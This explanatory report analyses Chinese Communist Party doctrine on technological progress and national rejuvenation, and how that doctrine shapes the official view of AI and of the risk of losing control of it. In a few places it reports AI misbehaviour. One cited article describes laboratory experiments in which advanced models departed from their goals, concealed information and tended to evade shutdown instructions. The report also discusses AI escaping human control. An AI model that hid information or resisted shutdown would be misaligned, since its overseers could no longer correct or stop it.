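# Chinese Communist Party doctrine on technological progress and the risk of losing control of AI

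## What counts as official doctrine in China, and does it guide policy?

The Chinese Communist Party has governed China since 1949, and its official ideology is Marxism-Leninism. In the version its leaders teach today, the first task of socialism is to raise the country's productive capacity, mainly through technology. This report calls that view Marxist developmentalism. Official Chinese writing therefore presents artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a good that will bring growth and help restore China to the rank it held before its nineteenth-century defeats, an aim the Party calls national rejuvenation. Since 2023, however, the leadership has also endorsed statements about keeping AI under human control.

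That combination can be read in two ways. The doctrine may rule out existential concern, since an official who has learned that technology drives history forward has no approved way to say that a technology might end it. The safety sentences would then have to refer to smaller concerns, such as censorship or hacking. Or the doctrine may leave room for existential concern, because the Party also teaches that development and security belong together, and a machine that nobody can stop is clearly a security problem.

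Both readings assume that doctrine influences policy. If leaders make decisions for other reasons and cite Party theory only for show, then doctrine does little to block or permit anything.

### The dangers in question

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost every mental task. An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability as AI systems improve their own successors.

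Chinese scientists know these ideas well. In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen, the director of a major Chinese AI laboratory, and several colleagues argued that a self-improving system could set off an intelligence explosion, and that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic" (Matt Sheehan, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, 2024).

People can lose control of an AI system without human survival being at risk. For example, a trading program is out of control if its owners cannot switch it off for an hour, even if no one dies as a result. So the Party can endorse human control over AI in a document without conceding that AI could threaten human survival.

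### The Party and the state

China has a Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the Party's ranks above the state's. The Party has nearly 100 million members. Every five years their delegates hold a Party Congress, which elects a Central Committee of several hundred leaders. The Politburo, with about two dozen members, and its small Standing Committee rank above the Central Committee. Xi Jinping has led the Party as general secretary since 2012. The state side includes the State Council, which is roughly a cabinet, its ministries, and a legislature, the National People's Congress. The two sides overlap heavily. Xi is also China's president, and Sheehan describes the Cyberspace Administration of China, which led the drafting of the country's first binding rules on algorithms, as the Party's main internet regulator.

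The Chinese Communist Party has to get its leaders to agree on a line and then get millions of subordinates to follow it. Howard Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research institute RAND, describes a separate system for each task. Leaders and their advisers argue in an internal system of restricted papers, the *neibu*. Once they have settled on a line, the propaganda apparatus releases it through the open system, the *gongkai*. Outsiders see only the open system, so the lack of public argument among leaders about AI and extinction doesn't show whether they are arguing about it in private.

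### Which texts carry weight

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress reports, Central Committee decisions, five-year plans | The collective leadership | Central Committee decision of July 2024 |
| Speeches by the general secretary | Xi himself | Speech of 2018 on AI |
| State Council plans and ministry regulations | The state, under Party direction | Rules on recommendation algorithms, 2021 |
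| Non-binding frameworks and ethical norms | A regulator or its expert committee | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 and 2025 |
| Unsigned editorials and commentator articles in the Party press | Editors with Central Committee approval | Commentary explaining a new policy |
| Signed articles in the Party press | The author, with an editor's consent | An official's essay |
| Papers and remarks by scholars | The scholar | Gao's paper of 2021 |

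Wang ranks collective documents above Xi's speeches, which many outsiders would put first because he holds so much power. Wang's reason is that collective documents come at the end of a long fight over wording. The drafters of a Party Congress report take in several thousand proposed revisions over about a year. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that publishes annotated translations of such texts, likewise calls the Congress report "arguably the most authoritative document" in the system. Speeches are often where an idea starts. ChinaTalk's *20th Party Congress Report Crash Course* gives the example of Jiang Zemin, general secretary until 2002, who expounded his theory of the "Three Represents" in July 2001, more than a year before a Congress adopted it. The difference in authority between speeches and collective texts has probably narrowed under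 Xi, since Party offices now check new regulations against his speeches, but the history of one of his own slogans, described below, shows that it remains.

The lower half of the table ranks sources by both legal force and value as evidence of doctrine. A ministry can use a regulation to shut down a company's product, while a newspaper editorial has no legal force. But an unsigned editorial in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, may be better evidence of doctrine than the regulation, since it carries the Central Committee's approval. Commentator articles rank just below editorials. *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, and *Study Times*, the newspaper of the school that trains senior officials, publish both institutional commentary and essays by individuals, so an article's authority depends more on who wrote it than on which publication it appeared in.

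Bylines can mislead, though. *People's Daily* runs pieces on foreign affairs under the name "Zhong Sheng", a pun on "voice of the centre". Wang treats them as authoritative, but Michael Swaine eventually concluded that they were at best a prominent kind of non-authoritative source. Swaine's work with the former CIA analyst Alice Miller is the basis for the guide in The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017). There is less doubt at the bottom of the scale. An article signed by a scholar or Party member does not commit the Party, however senior the author. In 2015 the head of the Central Committee's office for Party history wrote a signed article in a Beijing city newspaper on the history of the phrase "national rejuvenation", and Wang counts even that as only semi-authoritative.

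### Fixed formulations

A fixed formulation, or *tifa*, is a phrase that the leadership approves and everyone below repeats word for word. These phrases have specific meanings that can be worked out from public sources, though they sound like padding to an outsider. According to Wang, a tifa states a political judgement, can be traced to the leadership, circulates through Party organs for study, and very often names or settles a conflict between two goals.

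The wording is rigid because the Party presents its judgements as scientific findings, so changing the words changes the finding. Two writers warned in *People's Daily* in 1978 that "a minute difference in tifa is a massive difference in theory". Officials show loyalty by repeating the leader's phrase, a practice called *biaotai*, "declaring one's position". If an important body leaves out a phrase that everybody is supposed to repeat, or uses a different one, that may be a sign of a dispute.

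The best worked example is also the formula that matters most for AI, *tongchou fazhan he anquan*, or "coordinating development and security". In 2002 Jiang declared development the Party's top priority in governing. Xi began trying out phrases that put security level with development in 2014, but the Central Committee's 2015 communiqué and the next five-year plan kept development on top, and Party media did not promote his alternatives. The Central Committee did not adopt the formula until 2020. Wang searched a database of Chinese newspapers and found the phrase 40 times in 2019, 655 times in 2020 and 1,594 times in 2021. He prefers "integrated approach" to "coordinating" as a translation, because *tongchou* implies planning two things as one whole. Xi still called development the Party's first priority in his 2022 Congress report.

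Xi, the most powerful Chinese leader in decades, needed six years to get one slogan into the collective documents. This is good evidence for ranking those documents above his speeches. It also suggests that a sentence about AI in one speech, even one of Xi's, may be an initial proposal that the leadership has not yet agreed to.

The method has limits. Outsiders could not have known in 2014 that Xi's phrases had met resistance, because the resistance became visible only when it ended. Wang, who admits to having misread formulations himself, says the method can show what the Party has done and sometimes why, but rarely what it will do next. Counting words is misleading. Analysts emphasised that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, although *Study Times* had told its readers a decade earlier not to read documents that way. Analysts learn more from where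 a phrase is placed, who approved it and whether others adopted it. In China Heritage's *Analysing the Chinese Leadership in an Era of Sex, Money and Power*, Miller insists that the method's premises still hold for analysts patient enough to use it.

### One word for safety and security

Even a correctly identified phrase can be ambiguous, and for AI the trouble sits in a single word. *Anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Take the sentence from Xi's 2018 speech that Matt Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, quotes with both renderings. It can come out in English as:

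- China must ensure that AI is *safe*, reliable and controllable.
- China must ensure that AI is *secure*, reliable and controllable.

"Safe and controllable" could express an engineer's worry about losing control of AI, with "controllable" meaning that operators can control the machine. "Secure and controllable" is about enemies and dependence. It means that nobody should be able to tamper with China's systems or cut off their supply, and that the technology should be under the Chinese state's control. In his 2024 article, Sheehan judged that when senior leaders used this phrase, the context pointed to national security and sovereign control.

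*Anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", depending on the context. Early Chinese rules on algorithms required *anquan* evaluations largely to keep politically sensitive content from spreading. In the Central Committee's July 2024 decision, the word appears in a passage on public safety, near food, drugs, biological hazards and disaster relief, and Sheehan interprets it there as referring to large-scale threats to the public. Using one translation throughout would therefore misrepresent the Party's concern about losing control of AI, either exaggerating it with "safety" or hiding it with "security".

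### Does doctrine move policy?

The best-known argument that official doctrine guides Chinese policy comes from Kevin Rudd, a former prime minister of Australia who has written at length on Xi's thought. In his 2022 Foreign Affairs essay, *The World According to Xi Jinping*, Rudd writes that under Xi "ideology drives policy more often than the other way around". Deng Xiaoping, who led China's market reforms, told a Party conference in 1981 to "dispense with theory", and by Rudd's account the next two leaders more or less did, until Xi brought theory back. Rudd argues that Xi reasons with two Marxist tools: historical materialism, which holds that history advances through class struggle towards socialism, and dialectical materialism, which holds that change comes from the collision of opposed forces. Xi concludes from these that capitalist powers must decline and that history favours China's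 rise.

Rudd's evidence that doctrine guides policy is partly that policy changes have followed doctrinal statements. In 2013 Xi warned propaganda officials, in a speech that later leaked, that regimes begin to disintegrate in the realm of ideas; purges and tighter Party control followed. In 2017 he declared "unbalanced and inadequate development" the central problem, and the state then pushed further into private business. This order of events is weak evidence by itself, since a politician may announce a plan that he formed for other reasons. Stronger evidence is that Xi adopted an economic programme that Rudd expects to slow growth, which a leader who cared only about results would be expected to avoid. Rudd also gives an example of theory leading to a mistake. In the 1950s Mao Zedong held that an American attack on China was dialectically inevitable. The attack never came, and Rudd thinks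 the belief may have delayed better relations with Washington by a decade.

The rival view is that leaders decide for practical reasons, chiefly to keep power, and find the theory afterwards. An anonymous former roommate of Xi's told American officials in 2009 that Xi was "supremely pragmatic and a realist", moved by ambition and self-protection, according to a record that the historian John Fitzgerald (2024) quotes against Rudd in *Does Xi's ideology matter?*. Fitzgerald himself doubts that Xi's doctrine *causes* his policies. He argues that Xi acts mainly out of fear for the regime's survival, and that officials learn from the Marxist vocabulary that an order is beyond argument. According to Neil Thomas's *The red thread*, Steve Tsang and Olivia Cheung's book *The Political Thought of Xi Jinping* similarly treats Marxism more as a way for Xi to communicate his politics than as their content.

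The strongest case against the idea that doctrine guides policy goes further than any of these scholars take it, though some of the best evidence for it comes from people who take doctrine seriously. Wang recounts that in 1986 the members of a Party group on political reform agreed on the content of the reform before spending two days debating what to call it. In 2013 the Central Committee raised the market's role in allocating resources from "fundamental" to "decisive". Anyone who studies Party formulations should consider that change important, but by Rudd's own account the reforms behind it had stalled by 2015 while state money poured into state firms. Xi had tied himself personally to "zero-Covid", the policy of stamping out every outbreak, but he dropped it at the end of 2022 after protests in several large cities. Thomas points out that Party texts reflected the change only afterwards.

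These cases weaken the idea that one can infer policy from doctrine, but they don't show that doctrine has no effect. Once leaders choose a phrase, some forty million officials must study it and act on it, and leaders cannot easily tell a bureaucracy of that size that the words meant nothing. Fitzgerald grants that Xi's statements predict policy reasonably well. Thomas rejects the dismissal of Xi's writings as "post-hoc intellectualisation" and finds that changes in Xi's language often come before changes in policy. That leaves a narrower disagreement over whether doctrine shapes what leaders want or only how they give orders.

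There is some direct evidence that doctrine influences AI policy without supplying most of its content. Sheehan, who traced the origins of Chinese AI rules in 2023, found that Xi's worldview and Party ideology helped to define what counted as a problem and ruled out some answers. Most of the content came from elsewhere. Scholars and journalists who had documented the plight of food-delivery workers got protections for them into the rules on recommendation algorithms, and the technology company Tencent supplied the term "deep synthesis", which regulators adopted in place of "deepfakes". Xi did not appear to be managing the details. That could change if leaders came to see AI as a threat to the regime, because he decides questions of that kind himself.

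### What each view predicts about AI

If Rudd is right, Chinese leaders would sincerely give little weight to warnings of extinction from AI. A leader who believes that history advances through technology has a reason to expect any danger from AI to be one more contradiction that the Party can resolve. Scientists' warnings would not appear in a Party Congress report until someone had fitted them into the theory, and the Party would probably adopt a new formulation before it imposed any serious new duty on developers. Leaders might even see an AI disaster in America as a failure of capitalism that confirmed the doctrine.

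If the Party uses doctrine to justify decisions it has already made, its official silence about extinction has more ordinary causes, such as the race with the United States and the wish to keep investment flowing. The silence would also be much less stable, because the leadership could start talking about existential risk within weeks of one bad accident at home. Theorists would find quotations to support the change later, much as the official texts caught up with the end of zero-Covid only after it happened.

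China's present push to develop AI is not evidence for one of these views over the other, because both Marxist theory and national ambition are reasons to pursue it. Better evidence comes from cases in which safety requires giving up some growth, or in which a leader adopts a phrase about control and no rule follows. Sheehan's account suggests a third possibility, that ministries and their advisers write requirements against loss of control well before the Party's highest texts contain a standard phrase for it.

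## Why does Chinese Marxism treat new technology as progress?

Chinese Marxists take their view of technology from Karl Marx's theory of history, *historical materialism*. The standard summary is Marx's 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He starts from the *productive forces*, the labour, tools, knowledge and materials with which a society produces. To use them, people enter into *relations of production*, which determine who owns the land and tools, who works for whom and who keeps the product. These relations make up a society's economic base. Its laws, politics and ideas, which Marx calls the *superstructure*, rest on that base.

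Change starts with the productive forces. People invent better tools and learn to use them, and for a while the existing relations of production help them do so. Eventually the same relations hold production back and become what Marx calls "fetters". Then a period of social revolution begins, in which new relations replace the old ones and the superstructure changes with them.

The usual example is the end of feudalism in western Europe. Lords owned the land, many peasants could not leave it without permission, and guilds decided who could practise a craft in the towns. Those rules suited hand tools and local markets, but not the owners of large workshops and, later, steam-powered factories, who needed to hire workers from anywhere and sell to anyone. On the Marxist account, these owners, the bourgeoisie, became strong enough to abolish the old rules, as they did in France after 1789. Marx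 expected capitalism to end the same way. He thought it would be the last form of production built on class conflict, because its industry also creates the material conditions for ending that conflict.

In Marxist theory, new technology counts as progress even when it hurts people at first. Marx knew that factories harmed their workers, but he thought they also brought the end of class society closer. He was also optimistic that problems could be solved. He wrote that mankind "sets itself only such tasks as it is able to solve", since a problem arises only when the means of solving it exist or are taking shape.

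### From political will to science

Marx held that new relations of production (the ways people organise production) never appear before the old society has developed the material conditions for them. Yet the Chinese Communists took power in 1949 in a poor farming country with little industry. Mao Zedong thought political change could come before economic development. In *On Contradiction*, an essay of August 1937 in the *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*, he granted that the productive forces generally decide the course of events, but argued that in some circumstances politics, theory and the relations of production could take over "the principal and decisive role".

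Mao went further in *Reading Notes On The Soviet Text Political Economy* (1961–62), his comments on a Soviet textbook, writing that "the full development of new productive forces is not the prerequisite" for changing backward relations of production. In his account, China's revolution began with propaganda. The Communists then seized power and changed the relations of production, and only after that could they develop technology on a large scale. He defended the slogan "politics in command" and asked what good machinery would do in the villages if the peasants' thinking stayed the same. Mao wanted growth, and the same notes call the development of the productive forces the purpose of the revolution, but he expected political will to produce it.

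In Mao's last decade, putting technology first became dangerous. Radicals denounced the "theory of productive forces", which they attributed to Liu Shaoqi, the head of state Mao had purged. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* recounts the persecution of scientists and the closure of schools and universities across the country during the Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976).

Deng Xiaoping reversed this on 18 March 1978, in his *Speech At the Opening Ceremony of the National Conference On Science*. His target was the Gang of Four, the radical leaders whom the Party had arrested after Mao's death. China was then pursuing "four modernizations", of agriculture, industry, defence, and science and technology, and by Deng's account the Gang had claimed that completing them would restore capitalism. Deng replied that socialism could not survive without them. His first point was that "science and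 technology are part of the productive forces", and he argued for it in steps:

- The productive forces consist of labour power and the means of production.
- The means of production always embody the science of their time, and a skilled worker carries some of that science in his head.
- Science is therefore part of the productive forces, and people who do scientific work for socialism are workers.

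Counting scientists as part of the working class meant that nobody could treat them as class enemies. Deng also said that they should have at least five-sixths of their working time for science instead of political meetings. He was settling whether science was politically respectable and did not consider whether a technology might be dangerous. The people who had doubted that science was respectable were now disgraced, which may still make it awkward for an official to argue against a technology in Marxist terms.

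The Party soon strengthened the claim. A Central Committee decision of March 1985 described modern science and technology as "the most active and decisive factor" in the productive forces, according to People's Daily Online's *"Science and technology are primary productive forces" in 1988* (2008). Deng openly amended Marx on 5 September 1988, when he told Gustáv Husák, the president of Czechoslovakia, that Marx had been right to count science among the productive forces but that his statement now seemed incomplete. Chinese officials still repeat Deng's full statement, published as *Science and Technology Constitute A Primary Productive Force*. The Chinese word translated as "primary" literally means "first". Deng also called for more spending on education, even if other fields had to slow down, and for higher pay for scientists and teachers.

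### One task for a very long time

Between those two speeches the Party also explained why a socialist country should spend generations on growth. Its leaders needed to justify markets and private business without admitting that China had become socialist too early or that it needed some capitalism. In his report to the 13th Party Congress in October 1987, Zhao Ziyang, then acting general secretary, said that China was socialist but only in the "primary stage of socialism", in which its productive forces still lagged far behind its social system. The Los Angeles Times (1987) quoted Zhao as saying that everything the Party wanted, from prosperity to the appeal of socialism abroad, "hinges on the growth of the productive forces". Whatever helped that growth was therefore "needed and allowed to exist by socialism".

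That sentence sets a permissive test for policy and leaves the task open for a long time. Two months before the Congress, Deng (1987) had said that China would need another 30 to 50 years of the next century to reach the level of a moderately developed country. The theory remained in use after Zhao's career ended in 1989. In 2007, before the 17th Congress, Premier Wen Jiabao wrote in *People's Daily* that China was still in the early stages of socialism, a phrase the China Media Project linked to Zhao's report.

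Jiang Zemin then made the productive forces part of the definition of the Party. His "Three Represents", first presented in February 2000, require the Party always to represent "the development trend of China's advanced production forces" (official English translation, China Daily, 2003), along with advanced culture and the interests of the great majority. The Party, which had spoken for workers and peasants, now also spoke for the people leading the economy. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, Jiang had in mind private entrepreneurs, scientists and technicians outside the state sector, managers in foreign-funded firms, and lawyers.

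Hu Jintao, general secretary from 2002 to 2012, changed the emphasis with his "Scientific Outlook on Development", which he launched in 2003 and the Party wrote into its constitution in 2007. "Scientific" refers to the method of planning, not to scientific research. Hu wanted growth that put people first and was comprehensive, coordinated and sustainable, after years of fast growth had harmed China's rivers, air and much of its countryside. He kept development as the Party's first concern, but his formula shows that a leader can criticize some kinds of growth while staying within the doctrine.

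Xi Jinping added the phrase *new quality productive forces* to the doctrine in September 2023, during an inspection tour of the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. *what are new productive forces?*, by the research firm China Policy, defines the phrase as covering emerging and "future" industries that grow through innovation rather than ever larger inputs of resources. Xi used it again at a Politburo study session on 31 January 2024 (Shi, 2024, *Strategic Significance of Accelerating the Development of New Quality Productive Forces*). A *Qiushi* article, carried in English by China Daily (2024), called Xi's conclusions "a further innovation in Marxist theory on productive forces". Another theorist, on the Marxism Research Network, a website for Chinese Marxist scholarship, called developing these forces "the solemn mission of a Marxist party".

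Deng's version is still doctrine under Xi. *Technological Innovation Spurring New Quality Productive Forces and Its Global Effect* notes that the report to the 20th Party Congress in 2022 repeats that science and technology are the primary productive forces. Xi uses his own phrase to specify which technologies Deng's version now applies to.

### AI as the newest productive force

At a Politburo study session in April 2025, Xi called AI a "strategic technology" leading a new revolution in science and industry. Writers who explain the doctrine start from those words. *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, September 2026), an article on AI and global governance, repeats Xi's description almost exactly and adds that AI is an important engine of new quality productive forces. Zhou treats AI as the latest step in a series, after mechanisation, electrification and computing, in which people build more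 and more of their own experience and knowledge into their tools.

The fullest derivation comes from Lan, in *Historical Materialist Reflections on the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay of March 2026. Lan uses Marx's list of the three things that production requires and claims that AI improves each of them:

| Marx's element | What it means | What AI adds, according to Lan |
|---|---|---|
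| Labourers | The people who work, with their skills | Takes over repetitive work and lets skilled people cooperate better |
| Means of labour | Tools and equipment | Autonomous robots, intelligent detection systems, digital platforms |
| Objects of labour | What people work on | New materials and energy sources, the deep sea and space, and data |

In Lan's view, AI also combines the three more efficiently, producing "a higher-order form of productive forces". He applies this to general AI in particular, which he describes as a revolutionary leap. The inclusion of data follows policy, since China formally added data to land, labour, capital and technology as a factor of production in 2020. Laruelle, in *China's Civilizational AI Project*, interprets this step as turning information into a resource for the Party to govern.

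Neither signed article is binding on the Party, but both are good evidence of how the doctrine applies to AI, because they base their arguments on Xi's own phrases and reach the same conclusion. Lan sees AI as new because it replaces some mental work, whereas earlier machines replaced physical work, and he treats this as a reason to expect a larger gain in production.

### The argument in premises

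The case for advancing AI can be set out in four lines:

1. The productive forces drive history forward.
2. The Party's first task is to develop the productive forces.
3. AI is the leading productive force of the present age.
4. Therefore the Party must advance AI.

The word "forward" in the first premise expresses a judgement that growing productive forces change society for the better. Without that judgement, nobody would have a duty to help them grow. Party theorists build it into the premise. An article on the Marxism Research Network calls the productive forces "the most active and revolutionary factor promoting social progress". A reader who doubts that history leads to improvement can accept everything Marx wrote about feudalism and still reject the first premise.

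The second premise is well established in the Party, since leaders from Deng to Xi have repeated it in one form or another. But the same article says that the Party develops the productive forces so that people's standard of living keeps rising. A technology that endangered the people would defeat that purpose, however much it added to output.

The third premise has the least basis in Marx because it is a judgement about which technology matters most. Xi's campaign also covers biotechnology, quantum computing, electric vehicles and advanced manufacturing. If AI disappointed the leaders, they could give it lower priority without changing the theory.

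If all three premises hold, there is a strong case for giving AI money, talent and official attention, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to slow it down. The conclusion does not settle how fast to develop AI, which systems to build or what precautions to take, and no premise establishes that the technology is safe. Deng's 1978 speech listed atomic energy beside computers and lasers among the new industries that science had created. Reactors can melt down even though atomic energy is a productive force, and AI can likewise be a productive force without being safe.

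The doctrine contains a reason for caution, though Lan does not spell it out. Labourers are one of the three elements of the productive forces, and Deng repeated the Party's saying that man is the most active productive force. By that definition, an AI that wiped out humanity would destroy the productive forces it was supposed to raise.

After placing AI in the Marxist line, Zhou's article warns that it may escape control and even threaten human safety if algorithms are biased, data are distorted or governance fails. Those causes could describe ordinary failures, but Zhou also describes laboratory experiments in which advanced models departed from their goals, concealed information and tended to evade instructions to shut down. The article shows that this concern can appear in print beside the standard praise of AI as a productive force, though one signed article cannot establish that the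 leadership shares it.

A theorist who holds that AI must be advanced needs a further premise to conclude that it is nothing to worry about. One candidate is Marx's remark that mankind sets itself only tasks that it can solve. Applied to AI, it would mean that the problem of controlling advanced systems arises only when the means of controlling them are at hand. The remark is weak support for that conclusion because Marx was generalising about how one social order replaces another. People who failed at that could usually try again, as European revolutionaries did several times in his century. We can't learn from that record about a failure that leaves nobody to make a second attempt.

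Lan starts from a different premise, that whether technology harms or frees people depends in the end on the social system that uses it. Lan writes that under capitalism, AI helps the owners of capital to monitor and exploit workers, while under socialism, public ownership and government supervision direct it towards the common good. Lan therefore warns against both the belief that technology can solve everything and a "pessimistic theory of technological catastrophe", and sees "no need for excessive worry".

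This argument is somewhat persuasive about the dangers Lan has in mind, such as unemployment, monopoly and inequality, because those depend on who owns the machines and how a government taxes and regulates them. It is much less persuasive about loss of control. If an AI system ignores its operators' instructions, it makes little difference whether the operators work for a private company or a socialist state. Lan has a separate reason for confidence, a claim that AI only simulates intelligence and remains an extension of the human brain, but the truth of that claim doesn't depend on whether a country is socialist.

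### Will the new forces unseat the Party?

Marx's theory is awkward for any government that promotes new technology, because if productive forces outgrow the order in which they develop, a party that builds the world's most advanced productive forces may be preparing its own replacement. *Xi Jinping and the Unsettling Logic of Marxist History*, published in India's World, raises this objection to Xi. His talk of new productive forces makes the objection harder to avoid because, as Shaun Breslin and Ren Xinyuan point out, the phrase implies to a Marxist a fundamental change in the economic structure itself, which is much more than a new industrial policy.

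The objection is older than Xi. The Gang of Four raised a crude version when they claimed that modernisation would end in capitalism. Mao had already raised a subtler one in his notes on the Soviet textbook, where he wrote that productive forces and relations of production keep coming into conflict under socialism too. He expected the growth of the productive forces to destroy arrangements that socialists of his day took for granted, including collective ownership and payment according to work, but he did not list Communist Party rule among them.

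According to India's World, Party ideologues reply that the Party guides the forces of history, that China's political system has already adapted to them, and that the "relations of production" in need of change are those inside firms. The magazine names none of the ideologues, but China Policy's *the theoretical value of new productive forces* describes a similar Party view, in which the Party guides the development of the productive forces and adapts the relations of production as those forces grow.

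Lan's essay gives the most detail on how relations of production would be adapted to AI. By "new relations of production", Lan means that the state should remove obstacles in the economic and scientific systems, build a unified national market, retrain workers and strengthen social insurance. These reforms are substantial, but a ministry can handle them. Marx used the term for which class owns the means of production, and in his theory a change in that ownership brings down laws and governments.

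Jiang's formula supports the claim that China's system has already adapted, because a Party that by definition represents the advanced productive forces can never become a fetter on them. But the formula states what the Party must do, and a party can fail to do it. India's World cites the recent crackdown on China's technology companies, which wiped out hundreds of billions in market value and frightened entrepreneurs, as a case in which the Party's wish for control got in the way of innovation.

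The most interesting of these replies is that the Party guides the productive forces, because this changes the argument for AI. The idea derives from Mao's 1937 concession that politics and theory can sometimes be decisive. Pateman, a scholar sympathetic to the Party, credits China's success under socialism to its leaders upholding this part of Mao's thought. Laruelle likewise finds that Xi's vocabulary presents technology as something the Party directs in the name of historical progress, whereas a liberal economist would see it as something markets do to society.

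If that is right, the productive forces do not determine the course of history by themselves, and the first premise of the argument for AI needs qualifying. The Party can then no longer say that it is historically obliged to build whatever technology makes possible. It could choose to hold a technology back, and the theorists who defend it against Marx's prediction have given it a Marxist justification for doing so. Lan accepts that the Party has this choice when he asks the state to set boundaries for AI research and to strengthen its ability to control AI and predict its risks.

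They built this defence against the political danger that new industries would create interests and demands the Party could not contain. A Party that faces new demands can still regulate, reform or repress. But the defence assumes that the Party can guide the technology, and it could not guide an AI system that no longer responded to anyone's instructions.

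## How does the aim of catching up with the West shape the official view of AI?

Marx's theory gives the Party a reason to develop AI, but the urgency comes from Chinese history. Between 1839, when the First Opium War began, and the Communist victory in 1949, foreign powers repeatedly defeated China, seized territory and ports, and dictated terms of trade. Britain won the first war with steamships and guns that the ruling Qing dynasty could not match, and took Hong Kong. British and French troops burned the emperor's Summer Palace in 1860. Japan destroyed China's northern fleet in the war of 1894–95 and overran much of the east of the country after 1937. Chinese officials and schoolteachers call this period the "century of humiliation".

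National rejuvenation is the Party's promise to reverse China's decline. The target date is 2049, the hundredth anniversary of the People's Republic. Xi called rejuvenation the nation's greatest dream in November 2012, two weeks after he became general secretary, while touring a museum exhibition about China's defeats and recovery. He also repeated the lesson that officials usually draw from the defeats, *luohou jiu yao aida* ("the backward get beaten").

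Stalin used an earlier version of the maxim in *The Tasks of Business Executives*, a February 1931 speech in which he told industrial managers that those who fall behind get beaten. He thought the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. He was answering people who had asked whether the country could industrialise a little more slowly, so communists were using this argument against slowing down long before anyone proposed slowing down AI.

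### An idea older than the Party

Kang Youwei, a reformer of the late Qing, reached much the same conclusion without Marx. In 1898 he took part in a short-lived attempt to modernise the imperial government, then fled abroad after a palace coup. Kang, who had travelled through Asia, Europe and the United States, disagreed with the many contemporaries who blamed China's decline on its culture. The Ideas Letter quotes his view that Europe's strength and China's weakness had "nothing to do with philosophy". In *Saving the Nation Through Material Means* he argued that a country's strength rested on material power. He wanted the state to send students to more advanced countries and, on their return, have them apply what they had learned to industry, machinery, infrastructure and the armed forces, above all the navy. He believed everything else would follow, without the social chaos that opponents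 of reform predicted.

Kang was a monarchist, so his case for technology does not depend on communism. A Chinese official who privately doubts historical materialism can still reach the official view of AI by Kang's reasoning, which requires only the premise that stronger countries prey on weaker ones.

In 1957 Mao promised that China would overtake Britain and catch up with the United States. The following year he launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to multiply steel and grain output at once. Peasants left the fields to smelt iron, much of it useless, in backyard furnaces, while local officials reported harvests that did not exist. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. In its 1981 resolution on the Party's history, the Central Committee blamed the campaign partly on impatience for quick results. Leaders seldom apply this official warning about haste to technology.

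China's leaders have also learned from more recent defeats, including other countries'. The American victory over Iraq in 1991 shocked Chinese commanders, and a Chinese military expert later judged that China's army had been "decades behind the Americans". According to The Ideas Letter, the leadership responded by ordering preparations for high-technology warfare. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 gave it another reason to want its own technology.

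### From world rank to everyday use

The State Council applied the aim of catching up with the West to AI in its New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017. Two months earlier, a program from Google's DeepMind had beaten Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked Go player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The plan has three stages, with goals set relative to other countries. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 added targets for how widely people and firms use the technology.

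| Date | 2017 plan | 2025 "AI Plus" policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some areas; core industry above 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | Smart devices and AI agents in use at a rate above 70 percent |
| 2030 | Lead the world overall and become its main centre of AI innovation; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | The same rate above 90 percent |
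| 2035 | | China enters a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society" |

Xi personally endorsed the effort on 31 October 2018, when the Politburo met to study AI. He called faster development of AI a "strategic question" that would decide whether China could seize the opportunities of the current revolution in science and industry. In the same speech, he asked for AI to be *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and controllable.

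Officials were still using the phrase more than seven years after Xi made this judgement, although AI had changed greatly in that time. In May 2026 Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government research institute for telecommunications and AI, repeated it in *Qiushi* and attributed it to Xi. Yu added that a correct grasp of AI's frontiers was necessary for winning the strategic initiative and achieving national rejuvenation.

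The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030, combines the two kinds of target. The Central Committee's proposals for the plan, adopted in October 2025, call for carrying out AI Plus in full, seizing the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications and bringing AI into every industry. "Commanding heights" is a military metaphor, which implies that someone else will take them if China does not. In the next sentence of the proposals, the Committee calls for stronger governance of AI through laws, policies and ethical norms.

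The emphasis on use also has a practical cause. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* attributes it largely to American export controls, which limit China's supply of advanced chips. China has concentrated on spreading cheap models that are close to the frontier. On this account, AI Plus is a way to compete with limited chips, and it does not show that the leadership has lost interest in China's rank.

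### How far behind is China?

Xi has told officials to "squarely face the gaps" with other countries in AI and redouble their efforts. Miao Wei, a former minister of industry, built on that instruction in a March 2026 *People's Daily* article, which the newsletter Tracking People's Daily translated in *Miao Wei Outlines China's Vision for AI Development & Governance* (2026). Miao claimed that China was catching up with and surpassing others through open-source models, which anyone may download and adapt. His term for this, *ganchao*, combines the two verbs in Mao's promise about Britain and America.

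Miao was less confident about money and chips. He wrote that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned capital spending of about 650 billion dollars for 2026. Leading Chinese AI companies had each spent around 100 billion yuan in 2025, or roughly 14 billion dollars, and the national AI investment fund held about 60 billion yuan. He added that Nvidia and other American firms still controlled advanced chips and the tools for developing software on them.

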